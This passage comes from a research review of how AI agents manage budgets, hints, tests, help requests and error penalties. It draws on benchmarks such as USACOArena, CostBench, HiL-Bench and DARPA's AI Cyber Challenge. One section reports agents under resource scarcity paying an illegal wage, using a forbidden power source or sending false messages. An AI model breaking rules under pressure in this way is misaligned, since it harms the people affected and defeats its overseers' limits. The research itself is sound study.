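The same noise affects the prompt experiment described earlier, in which Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini four different prompts. The aggressive prompt added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because it is less than the 2.5 points Gemini apparently lost when tests became free. The noise could also have hidden a real effect of several points, so the experiment only weakly supports the team's view that a model's style of play is built in.

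### Showing the agent what it has left

An agent can't adjust to a limit it doesn't know about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied web search agents with separate allowances for searching and opening pages. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.8 searches per question with an allowance of 30 and 14.2 with an allowance of 100. Liu and colleagues call this a rigid strategy, but the agent wasn't shown its allowance.

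Their remedy, Budget Tracker, adds a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and the number remaining. They tested it on web searches, customer-service conversations and software repairs:

| Test | Model | Allowance (calls) | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| | | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
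| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| | | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| | | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On BrowseComp, the agent with the tracker did as well with 10 calls per tool as the ordinary agent with 100, and each question cost 31% less. In customer service, the agent with the tracker adjusted to its budget as it should. The tracker lowered the average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4 under the tight limit and raised it slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8, under the loose one.

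The largest gain, in software repair, may have arisen simply because the agent could see it was running out of calls and finish its repair in time. Without the tracker, it used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so the limit must have cut many runs short. With a limit of 70 calls, which fewer runs would have hit, the gain fell from 18.6 points to 7.

The tracker's opening instructions also include advice for web searches, which is to try three to five queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remains and only one when less than 30% is left. The gains therefore reflect the countdown and the advice together, and they don't show that an agent can plan its spending from the numbers alone. Because the advice depends on the share of the budget left, not the amount, an agent with only ten searches starts with the same instructions as one with a hundred and could use half its budget in the first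 step.

Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate harness, BATS, which makes the agent keep a written plan and check each proposed answer. The agent then accepts the answer, continues or starts again, depending on the result of the check and the remaining budget. BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the ordinary agent. But it kept making new attempts until its allowance ran out, using 87 searches and $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and 10 cents for the ordinary agent.

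A version of BATS that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check still answered 18.7% of questions correctly. On a similar set of Chinese questions, it answered over 37% correctly for about 23 cents per question. Running the ordinary agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote cost more than twice as much for a similar result. BATS therefore uses money more efficiently, at least when it can stop early.

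In all these tests, each question or task had its own budget. Liu and colleagues do not settle how an agent should divide its resources, and they note that models often underestimate how much they use. Showing agents what they have left is unlikely to be enough on its own when several tasks share a budget. The agents in R3-Bench could see how many actions they had left but still divided them badly at both budget levels. Wang and colleagues found that many agents read the results of their tools and then kept the same plan.

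### Countdowns built into models

Model developers have started to provide such countdowns. In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep track of the tokens available to it during a conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. When its estimate was low, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if plenty of tokens remained. To prevent this, Cognition gave the model a window of a million tokens but stopped it at 200,000, so that its estimate would never run low.

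A feature that Anthropic introduced in 2026 lets operators set a model's token budget. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model sees a running countdown that covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output, and uses it to prioritize and finish in an orderly way. The example in the current documentation gives Claude Opus 5.5 a budget of 64,000 tokens to review some code and propose changes. Anthropic explains that operators can also carry over what remains from an earlier request. A contest could therefore use one countdown for several problems.

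These budgets are advisory, so a contest would still need a way to stop an agent that ignores them. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a separate cap on what an agent's session can cost. When the session reaches the cap, Anthropic's platform pauses the agent and keeps its files, so the operator can raise the cap and let it continue. A designer could use the countdown to inform the agent's choices and the cap to enforce the limit.

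### Prices that change partway through

A countdown shows an agent how much budget it has left, but the agent must also keep track of prices. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with travel-planning tasks in which the agent has to reach its goal as cheaply as possible. Each task is a chain of steps, each with a random cost between 15 and 25 units. The agent can buy steps one at a time or in packages. A package costs the sum of its steps, plus or minus a small random amount, so the agent has to compare many combinations to find the cheapest.

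GPT-5 chose the cheapest combination in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 83.7% and 35.2%. The models wasted less money than these figures suggest, because the alternatives cost almost the same. A simple rule that always took the lowest price per step found the cheapest combination in only 11% of five-step tasks, but it overpaid by 0.27 units on a total of about 100. The models found the cheapest combination more often when the researchers widened the price differences.

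In other runs, all the prices changed partway through without an announcement. GPT-5's share of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5's share was only 34.9%. In comparison runs, a tool stopped working and the agent received an error message. This altered the cheapest route more than the price changes did, yet the two models lost only about 5 to 10 points. They seem to have been fairly good at replanning once they knew they had to, but much worse at noticing a change themselves.

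This fits the results with Budget Tracker, where agents also did better when the harness showed them the relevant number. Anyone running a contest with changing prices would therefore need to decide whether to announce each change. Without announcements, the contest would mostly test whether agents reread the price list. CostBench covers only travel planning and sets no spending limit, so it can't show what an agent would do if a price rise made its plan unaffordable.

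### What agents drop when resources are short

Agents can sharply reduce optional work when a limit tightens. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with their own tasks could also do favours for another agent. With 15 turns per task, they did so 86% of the time. The rate fell to 43% with eight turns and to zero with four, while the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling them to help when possible, raised the rate to 87% with the same four turns, so they had been able to help but by default had put their own tasks first.

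Agents may also break rules when resources are scarce. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes scarcity as a situation in which following the rules takes more resources than the agent has. The best experiment on this, in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), tightened a cost target in steps until it implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage and three refused. None broke the law in a matched version whose target stayed above the minimum. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), simulated agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B shared a battery fairly until it was empty, then all switched to a forbidden power source. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Trading agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message,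 such as a false statement, but the researchers did not vary the stock experimentally. The odds ratio also fell to 1.10, which could easily be chance, when they used labels from three AI judges.

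## Do agents buy hints and tests when they need them?

Agents often fail to buy help that would be worth its price, and they buy help that is of no use to them. In USACOArena, the two best models bought almost no hints, while two much weaker ones bought hundreds. Agents also made both mistakes in other experiments, which offered more useful help.

### When a hint is worth its price

An agent should buy a hint when

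Δp × v > c × λ

where Δp is how much the hint raises the chance of solving the problem, v is the problem's points, c is everything the hint costs in credits, and λ is what a credit could earn elsewhere (the shadow price from the knapsack example). The listed price is only part of c, because the agent also pays to read the hint.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro is stuck on a Gold problem in USACOArena, worth 5 points, and could buy a solved example for 1,500 credits. Suppose the example is 2,000 tokens long and Gemini rereads it in ten more calls on the problem. If a credit is worth a millionth of a dollar, as estimated earlier, each input token costs Gemini 1.25 credits. Reading the example then costs 25,000 credits, which brings the total cost of the hint to 26,500. Gemini earned about one point per million credits in the main experiment, so those credits would have earned about 0.027 points elsewhere.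 The hint is worth buying if it raises the chance of a solution by more than about half a percentage point.

Requesting the hint also takes a model call. If that call cost as much as Gemini's average call on a single problem, about 183,000 credits, the hint would have to add about 4 percentage points to be worth buying. The threshold was probably lower, because a request needs little reasoning and Gemini usually finished with credits left over. Gemini should therefore have bought any hint with a reasonable chance of helping.

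### Five kinds of hint

USACOArena sells hints at five levels:

| Level | What the agent supplies | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A fixed document on contest strategy, time management and debugging |
| 1 | The problem | A textbook passage that matches terms in the problem |
| 2 | The name of an algorithm or data structure | A textbook passage about it |
| 3 | The problem | A similar past problem with its solution and an explanation |
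| 4 | A topic and a difficulty level | A past problem on that topic with its solution |

For levels 1 to 3, the server uses BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For level 1, it cuts the top-ranked passage to 1,000 characters, or about 170 words. A passage that short can describe what an algorithm does but has little room to show how to apply it.

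The search for similar problems may also return ones that share many words with the current problem but need a different method, because contest problems usually hide the algorithm behind a story. Levels 2 and 4 avoid this, but they help only an agent that already knows which topic it needs. The hints come from two public websites, USACO Guide and Algorithms for Competitive Programming, which the models may well have seen in training.

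None of the five levels explains how to solve the problem. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such explanations help by giving 19 models the editorials for 83 contest problems. An editorial is a solution explanation written by the people who set or tested the problem. With one attempt per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 43.4% to 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16.9% to 48.2%. When the models wrote their own editorials first, the average success rate barely changed (23.2% without and 23.1% with), so the gain came from the information in the editorials and not from the extra planning step.

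A gain the size of Gemini's would be worth about 1.4 points on a Gold problem. At its usual rate, Gemini would need about 1.4 million credits to score that much elsewhere. Agents would therefore face a real decision about whether to buy an editorial that cost around a million credits, which they don't face with hints that cost 1,500.

### What the models bought

Zhou and colleagues report how many credits each model spent on hints per contest, but not how many hints it bought. The range of purchases below is an inference from the cheapest and most expensive hints, at 500 and 1,500 credits:

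| Model | Credits spent on hints | Implied purchases | Share of all credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 560,200 | 370–1,120 | 4.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 161,700 | 110–320 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21,900 | 15–44 | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19,800 | 13–40 | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 10,000 | 7–20 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,500 | 2–5 | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,400 | 1–3 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 1,100 | 1–2 | 0.02% |

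Qwen had only 36 submissions rejected per contest, so it bought at least ten hints for every rejected program.

The hints cost Qwen far more than their listed price because it also spent credits on the calls it made to buy them. In the qualifying rounds, each call used 10,000 to 13,000 credits. At that rate, the 11.2 million credits it spent on inference per contest would pay for roughly 900 to 1,100 calls, so at least a third of its calls may have gone to buying hints. Those calls would have cost several million credits, while the hints themselves cost 560,000. This estimate is rough because calls in a full contest may be longer or shorter than in a qualifying round.

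### Unaware of being stuck, or right not to buy?

Zhou and colleagues write that agents "consistently fail to purchase hints even when hopelessly stuck in a loop". They call this a metacognitive deficit, meaning the models can't judge their own progress well enough to see that they need help. But their figures fit this description only for Gemini, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen and GLM-4.5 kept buying hints that apparently weren't helping.

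A simpler explanation for the few purchases is that the hints were of little use. Making hints free did not raise Gemini's or GPT-5-Codex's score. An agent that buys a few hints, learns nothing from them and stops would spend about as much as Gemini did.

The heavy buyers' poor results are weaker evidence that the hints were useless, because a weak model may be unable to use even a good hint, and hints that didn't help Qwen might still have helped Gemini. In the editorial experiment, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose only from 4.8% to 8.4% when it was given the full solution in words.

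Some evidence also suggests that agents don't know when they are stuck. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents still thought they could succeed late into runs that later failed. But an agent can be wrong about its progress and still lose nothing by refusing a useless hint, so a low number of purchases alone can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers could separate the two by giving out free hints at random. Whenever an agent had three programs rejected on the same problem, the harness would provide a hint in half of the runs and an unrelated text of the same length in the other half. If the hints raised the success rate by more than the threshold calculated above, agents that refused to buy them were losing points; otherwise, they were right to refuse. The researchers could also directly measure each agent's awareness of being stuck by asking it, before it received either text,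 how likely it was to succeed.

Such an experiment would need about a thousand runs in each group to detect the effect of a weak hint, such as a rise from 10% to 14%. About 40 would be enough to detect a rise as large as Gemini's with editorials.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a similar comparison into its tasks. An agent has to make a plan, but a person holds some of the facts it needs. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the decision. The benchmark also includes matching facts that leave the plan unchanged. An agent that asks about neither kind of fact is asking too little, while one that asks only about the facts that matter shows good judgment.

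### Tests that agents run themselves

An agent also buys information when it tests its own code. A test is worth the credits if it is likely enough to reveal a mistake the agent can fix. In USACOArena, a submission costs few credits and already shows whether a program works, so an agent's own tests are useful mainly for finding out why a program fails.

Zhou and colleagues don't list tests separately in their breakdown of spending, but they report that GPT-5-Codex tested its code often. They entered it against the standard GPT-5 in three matches on the US Open problems. The judge accepted 68.2% of GPT-5-Codex's submissions and only 12.9% of GPT-5's, but the contest hardly rewards accuracy, and GPT-5 won every match, with an average of 20.3 points to 8.0. The matches don't show whether testing itself lowered GPT-5-Codex's score, because it also attempted fewer problems and used 8 million credits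 to GPT-5's 14 million.

Better evidence comes from software repair, where agents can write new tests before they hand in a fix. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 500 real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 97.6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether testing helps.

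Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four of the models, telling them to write more tests or fewer. The new instructions made the models start or stop writing test files on 36.8% to 93.2% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the number of calls or tokens changed considerably for three of the models.

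This resembles the random-hint experiment because the researchers changed how often agents tested but kept the tasks the same. The result suggests that agents usually lose little by skipping new tests. However, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points from new tests, and agents could run the project's existing tests under either instruction.

Agents may also test out of habit, however much a test reduces their reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a data file without specifying its format. The model could run a test that revealed one detail of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or try its code and see what happened. Each test or attempt reduced the final reward by a certain percentage, and the researchers varied which of the two reduced it more.

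The model always ran a test before its first attempt, even when attempts were cheaper. Training it on a reward that included the costs raised its score, but it still always tested first. It began to adjust to the costs only when the researchers also gave it the probability of each format, which a separate program had estimated from the file's name. Adding these probabilities raised the average reward slightly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

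### Agents that ask for too little help

Help is clearly useful when a task is impossible without it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One task, for example, asks for the number of quick pit stops in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, played by another model, which answers only questions about the missing facts. Questions are free, but irrelevant ones lower a separate score for how well the agent asks.

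Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the programming tasks, no model got above 10% when it had to ask.

These drops make the agents seem to ask less often than they did, because a single missing fact is enough to fail a task. Claude obtained 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks. If its chance of obtaining each fact were independent, it would obtain all of them in only about 16% of attempts at a task with an average number of missing facts. GPT-5.4 obtained only 23% of the facts. Neither price nor useless answers can explain this, so these agents either failed to notice what they didn't know or guessed when they should have asked.

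Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, studied a cheap model that can consult a more expensive one. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave advice up to four times per task. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to consult, including choosing moments at random. These are the averages from three runs on 50 software repairs:

| Who or what decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
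|---|---|---|---|
| No advice available | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The agent | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| A fixed rule (at the start, at the end and when progress stalls) | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| A trained controller | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| The expensive model does all the work | none | 62.0% | $45.90 |

Advice at random moments raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. When the agent chose when to ask, the gain was slightly larger with about a sixth as many consultations, which suggests that it chose its moments fairly well. However, it asked too rarely, and often too late. In this benchmark, 77% of its requests came in the last third of the run, compared with 47% of the controller's.

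The controller is a separate program that decides when the agent should get advice, based on three signals: how far the run has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. It learned from 50 other repair tasks, with a small deduction for each consultation. Its lead over the agent's own choices was smaller on two other benchmarks, at about 5 percentage points for command-line work and about 6 for customer service.

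An agent may ignore advice even when it arrives at the right time. In 58% of the repairs that still failed under the controller, the main cause was that the agent received relevant advice but didn't act on it. An experiment with random hints should therefore measure how much each agent gains from them, as well as whether the hints are correct.

### Models that buy help at a certain loss

Models can also buy far too much help when the offer is in front of them. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven small and medium-sized open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each one, a model could answer or hand the question to an expert with a stated accuracy of 60%, 80% or 95%. A correct answer earned one point from either source, but the expert charged a fee and a waiting cost. A model that wants the highest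 score should consult when

chance of being right alone < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own scored zero. The models still consulted the expert on between 20.8% and 94.1% of questions. Raising the waiting penalty from zero to 0.1 points should have reduced requests, but four of the models asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points averaged over all fees and levels of expert accuracy. The models also largely ignored how accurate the expert was. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by at least 42 percentage points, but no model's rate rose by more than 6.

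All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, so poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation. They had some sense of when they needed help but didn't weigh that need against the price. The same may be true of Qwen3-235B in USACOArena, where every turn's instructions listed hints among the available actions.

You and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and recorded the first token of each reply, so the models had little opportunity to work out the costs. This probably made the results worse. Ding and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B could reason, the share of factual questions it paid to look up fell from 97.7% to 61.4%, and its average reward rose from 0.244 to 0.283. But the problem extends beyond the seven models. You and colleagues also tested 46 models from nine developers, and at the highest cost, 16 of them clearly asked for help on more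 than half of the questions.

Training reduced the losses in three of the models, but a simple rule outside the model also worked. A study by You and colleagues let eight models answer trivia questions or pass them to Qwen3-32B. Applying the formula above to the same answers raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question compared with the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. An operator who knows roughly how often a model is right can therefore decide when it should buy help, at least when the questions are similar and the help is equally reliable for all of them.

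## Do penalties for wrong answers change what agents attempt?

A penalty for wrong answers should stop an agent from submitting work that will probably fail. USACOArena's penalty is too small to do this. In a 2025 security contest that deducted points for errors, teams built systems that held back their riskier submissions. When language models decide for themselves whether to answer, they mostly keep answering, however large a penalty the prompt states.

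### When a submission is worth the risk

Suppose a correct submission earns v points, a wrong one loses c points, and not submitting costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, submitting gains pv − (1 − p)c points on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (v + c)

On a one-point question with a penalty of a quarter of a point, the agent should answer if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. With a penalty of nine points, it needs more than 90%. The threshold depends on the penalty relative to the reward, so the same penalty discourages attempts at low-scoring problems more than at high-scoring ones. With USACOArena's point values, a half-point penalty would set the threshold at 33% for a Bronze problem and about 5% for a Platinum one.

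Under a budget, the agent also pays to produce the program. If that takes k credits, and λ is again the shadow price of a credit, the threshold becomes

p > (c + kλ) / (v + c)

In USACOArena, c is zero because rejected programs matter only in ties. At the rates used earlier to value hints, one more call by Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Gold problem is worth making if its chance of success is above about 4%. If an agent expects to finish with credits left over, its λ is zero and another call is worth making at any chance of success above zero.

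### Dozens of submissions on one problem

Even in a tie, USACOArena's charge of 100 credits for a rejected program hardly matters. Zhou and colleagues report that Gemini used 137,433 credits in three calls on one easy problem, so the charge is about 0.2% of the average used per call. An agent that spent a million fewer credits on inference than its tied rival could have 9,999 more rejected programs and still win the tie.

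Gemini's separate runs on 48 problems show how much repeated submission earned. Grouping its submissions by how many it had already made on the same problem gives the following:

| Submission on a problem | Number made | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| 2nd to 10th | 210 | 16 | 8% |
| 11th or later | 419 | 3 | 0.7% |

Gemini made 35 to 49 submissions on 11 of the 15 problems it never solved. On 13 of the 15, the recorded result passed at most one hidden test, so there is little sign that it was getting closer.

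The three late successes earned nine points in total and came with 416 rejections, so a penalty of just over 0.02 points per rejection would have cancelled the gain. The rules had no such penalty, and Gemini had nothing else to spend its credits on in these runs. Continuing was therefore the right choice if there was any chance of success, so the high rejection counts are not evidence that Gemini is bold.

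Comparing two agents under the same rules is more informative. In the three matches described earlier, which had 36 problems in total, the standard GPT-5 attempted 26 and GPT-5-Codex attempted 16. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-Codex in all three, even though it had about seven programs rejected for every problem it solved, while GPT-5-Codex had about one rejected for every two problems it solved.

GPT-5 would have won even with a penalty of 0.2 points per rejection. It can't have solved more than the 26 problems it attempted, so it had at most about 59 rejections per match. It would therefore have lost at most 12 points, slightly less than its average lead of 12.3. A larger penalty could have reversed the result, but the published figures don't show exactly how large it would have to be.

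The two agents clearly differ in how readily they submit, though the prompt's confusing mention of a 100-point penalty may have contributed to the difference. An agent that took the penalty literally should submit a Bronze solution only if it is 99% sure and a Platinum solution only if it is 91% sure. GPT-5 evidently didn't follow these thresholds, but GPT-5-Codex might have, if it was overconfident about the programs it submitted.

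Zhou and colleagues changed the other rules but not the penalty, so their results can't show whether a higher penalty would make an agent more selective. One way to test this would be to deduct half a point for each rejected submission and see whether GPT-5 and Gemini submit less.

### A contest in which errors cost points

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, on 48 scored challenges containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

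Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), an input that demonstrated a flaw earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost only 0.01% of its points. At 50% accuracy it lost 6%, and at 25% it lost 32%.

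The penalty for an error therefore depended on how many errors the system had already made. Suppose a system has 20 points from four accurate submissions on one challenge and is considering a patch worth 6 points. If it has made no errors, a wrong patch would lose it 0.03 points, so the patch is worth submitting even with a 1% chance of being right. After six errors, another would lose it 0.69 points, so the patch would need about a 10% chance of being right to be worth submitting.

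A system could earn up to 4 extra points by linking a demonstration of a flaw to the patch that fixed it. Incorrect links carried a harsher penalty than other submissions. If the demonstration and patch were both valid but belonged to different flaws, the system lost as many points as a correct link would have earned. Submitting a link therefore raised its expected score only if the match was more than 50% likely to be correct.

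DARPA based these rules on what would help or annoy the people who maintain software. Duplicate demonstrations of a flaw didn't count as errors, but duplicate patches did. A patch that broke the program's normal functions earned nothing but didn't count as an error, because developers routinely revise patches after seeing test results.

### Budgets, spending and the cost of errors

Each team had $50,000 for language models and $85,000 for cloud computing. If a system exceeded either budget, its later submissions didn't count, but unspent money earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues report the following:

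| Team | Final score | Points lost through inaccuracy | Patches correct | Language models | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 84% | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 79% | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 32% | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 23% | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 100% | $2,900 | $54,900 |
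| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 75% | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 33% | $600 | $7,100 |

Together the teams spent about 38% of the money available, and no team used up either budget. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the cost as about $152 per successful submission. The low spending may not have been deliberate, since several systems partly or completely stopped working during the contest and Shellphish had set its language-model budget incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues consider such failures the main reason for the differences in score.

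The accuracy rule decided second place. Without it, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220, but Theori instead finished 8.7 points behind. According to Trail of Bits (2025), second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so inaccurate submissions cost Theori $1.5 million.

Theori's approach was less clearly a mistake at the time. The 16.3 points it lost were worth less than three full-value patches, so a looser filter would have made up for the loss if it had let through a few more correct patches. But most of the invalid submissions by Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on a few challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. If so, the errors were more a design flaw than a calculated gamble.

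### How the teams adapted

The systems submitted most freely where errors were penalized least. All seven submitted demonstrations of flaws as soon as they had them, since duplicates carried no penalty. With patches, four teams calculated the smallest set that would fix every crash they had found, to avoid submitting duplicates. Shellphish also waited at least an hour before submitting, so that it could choose from more candidates.

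Three teams wrote patches for suspected flaws that they couldn't yet demonstrate, and all three delayed these riskier patches. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Teams could also lose points directly on the links they submitted between demonstrations and patches, and they mostly submitted pairs that their systems had produced together. Of the 99 links of all types, 91 were correct.

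Some teams were probably too cautious. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false, and a system could earn up to 1 point for each report it judged correctly. Trail of Bits answered only when it had a demonstration that matched the report. This happened once and earned it 1 point. 42-b3yond-6ug let a language model judge all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7 points.

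*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its winning system, says false submissions would "significantly degrade the overall score". But the scoring formula barely penalizes a system as accurate as Team Atlanta's, which lost 0.4 points out of 393. A penalty that sounds severe may therefore change designers' choices more than its size justifies.

This shows that people respond to penalties when they design systems. The designers read the scoring guide months in advance, had three practice rounds, and wrote many of the delays and filters into the code. We can't infer from this whether a language model would work out similar rules from a prompt.

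### Telling a model that errors cost points

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests lead models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

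They propose that each question state a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula comes from solving the earlier threshold for the penalty, with a correct answer worth one point. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 90% gives 9.

Stating the target matters because the best level of caution depends on the penalty. If the prompt doesn't state it, a model's level of caution may suit one penalty but not another, so changing the penalty could reverse the ranking of two models. A model given the target can do best at every target by adjusting its caution. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do this. In a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they again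 argue that tests based only on accuracy reward unwarranted guessing.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned zero, and a wrong answer lost between 0 and 100 points, as stated in the prompt. The models also reported how confident they were. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is more than 99% sure.

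The models answered almost every question at every penalty level, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold from outside, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. These are average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that results at different penalties are comparable:

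| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models, as a similar rule did when models had to decide whether to pay an expert. But even with the rule, all ten scored below zero, the score a model would have got by declining every question. The remaining losses came from overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash was 89% confident on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues emphasise that models detect their own uncertainty but don't act on it. On these questions, the models' estimates of their uncertainty were also far too inaccurate.

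*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, declined more questions as the confidence threshold in its instructions rose. Without a stated threshold, it became more likely to decline than to answer when its confidence fell below about 39%. With a stated threshold, it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

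The form of the instruction may explain why the two results differ. Gemma was given the threshold, whereas the ten models were given a penalty and had to work out the threshold. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, questions and measures of confidence. Researchers could check it by giving one model the same questions with the penalty alone, with the threshold alone, and with both together, as in the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed.

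Neither experiment involved an agent that could run code and try again after a rejection. In USACOArena, an agent also learns from a rejection that its approach doesn't work, which may help with the next attempt. This makes an early submission worth somewhat more than the value given by the threshold formula. Still, models that ignore a 100-point penalty on a single question seem unlikely to respond to a 100-credit penalty in a contest.

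### Skill, calibration and attitude to risk

One objection to penalties is that they mix several abilities in one score. If two agents can solve the same problems but one is overconfident and submits more wrong answers, the overconfident agent will score lower. An agent that judges its chances accurately may also score lower if it avoids risky attempts that would gain points on average. Someone who only wants to know which model writes better code would learn more from a test without penalties.

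Supporters can reply that these traits matter just as much once an agent is at work. A maintainer who receives ten patches, seven of them wrong, must spend time finding the three good ones. DARPA wanted its scoring to reflect this kind of real-world value. By the same reasoning, if checking a patch takes little time, an agent that submits a good patch it is only 80% sure of is more useful than one that withholds it.

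The reply depends on setting the penalty at the right level. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. No single penalty can match both a wrong patch in a draft, which wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and one in a hospital's software, which could do serious damage.

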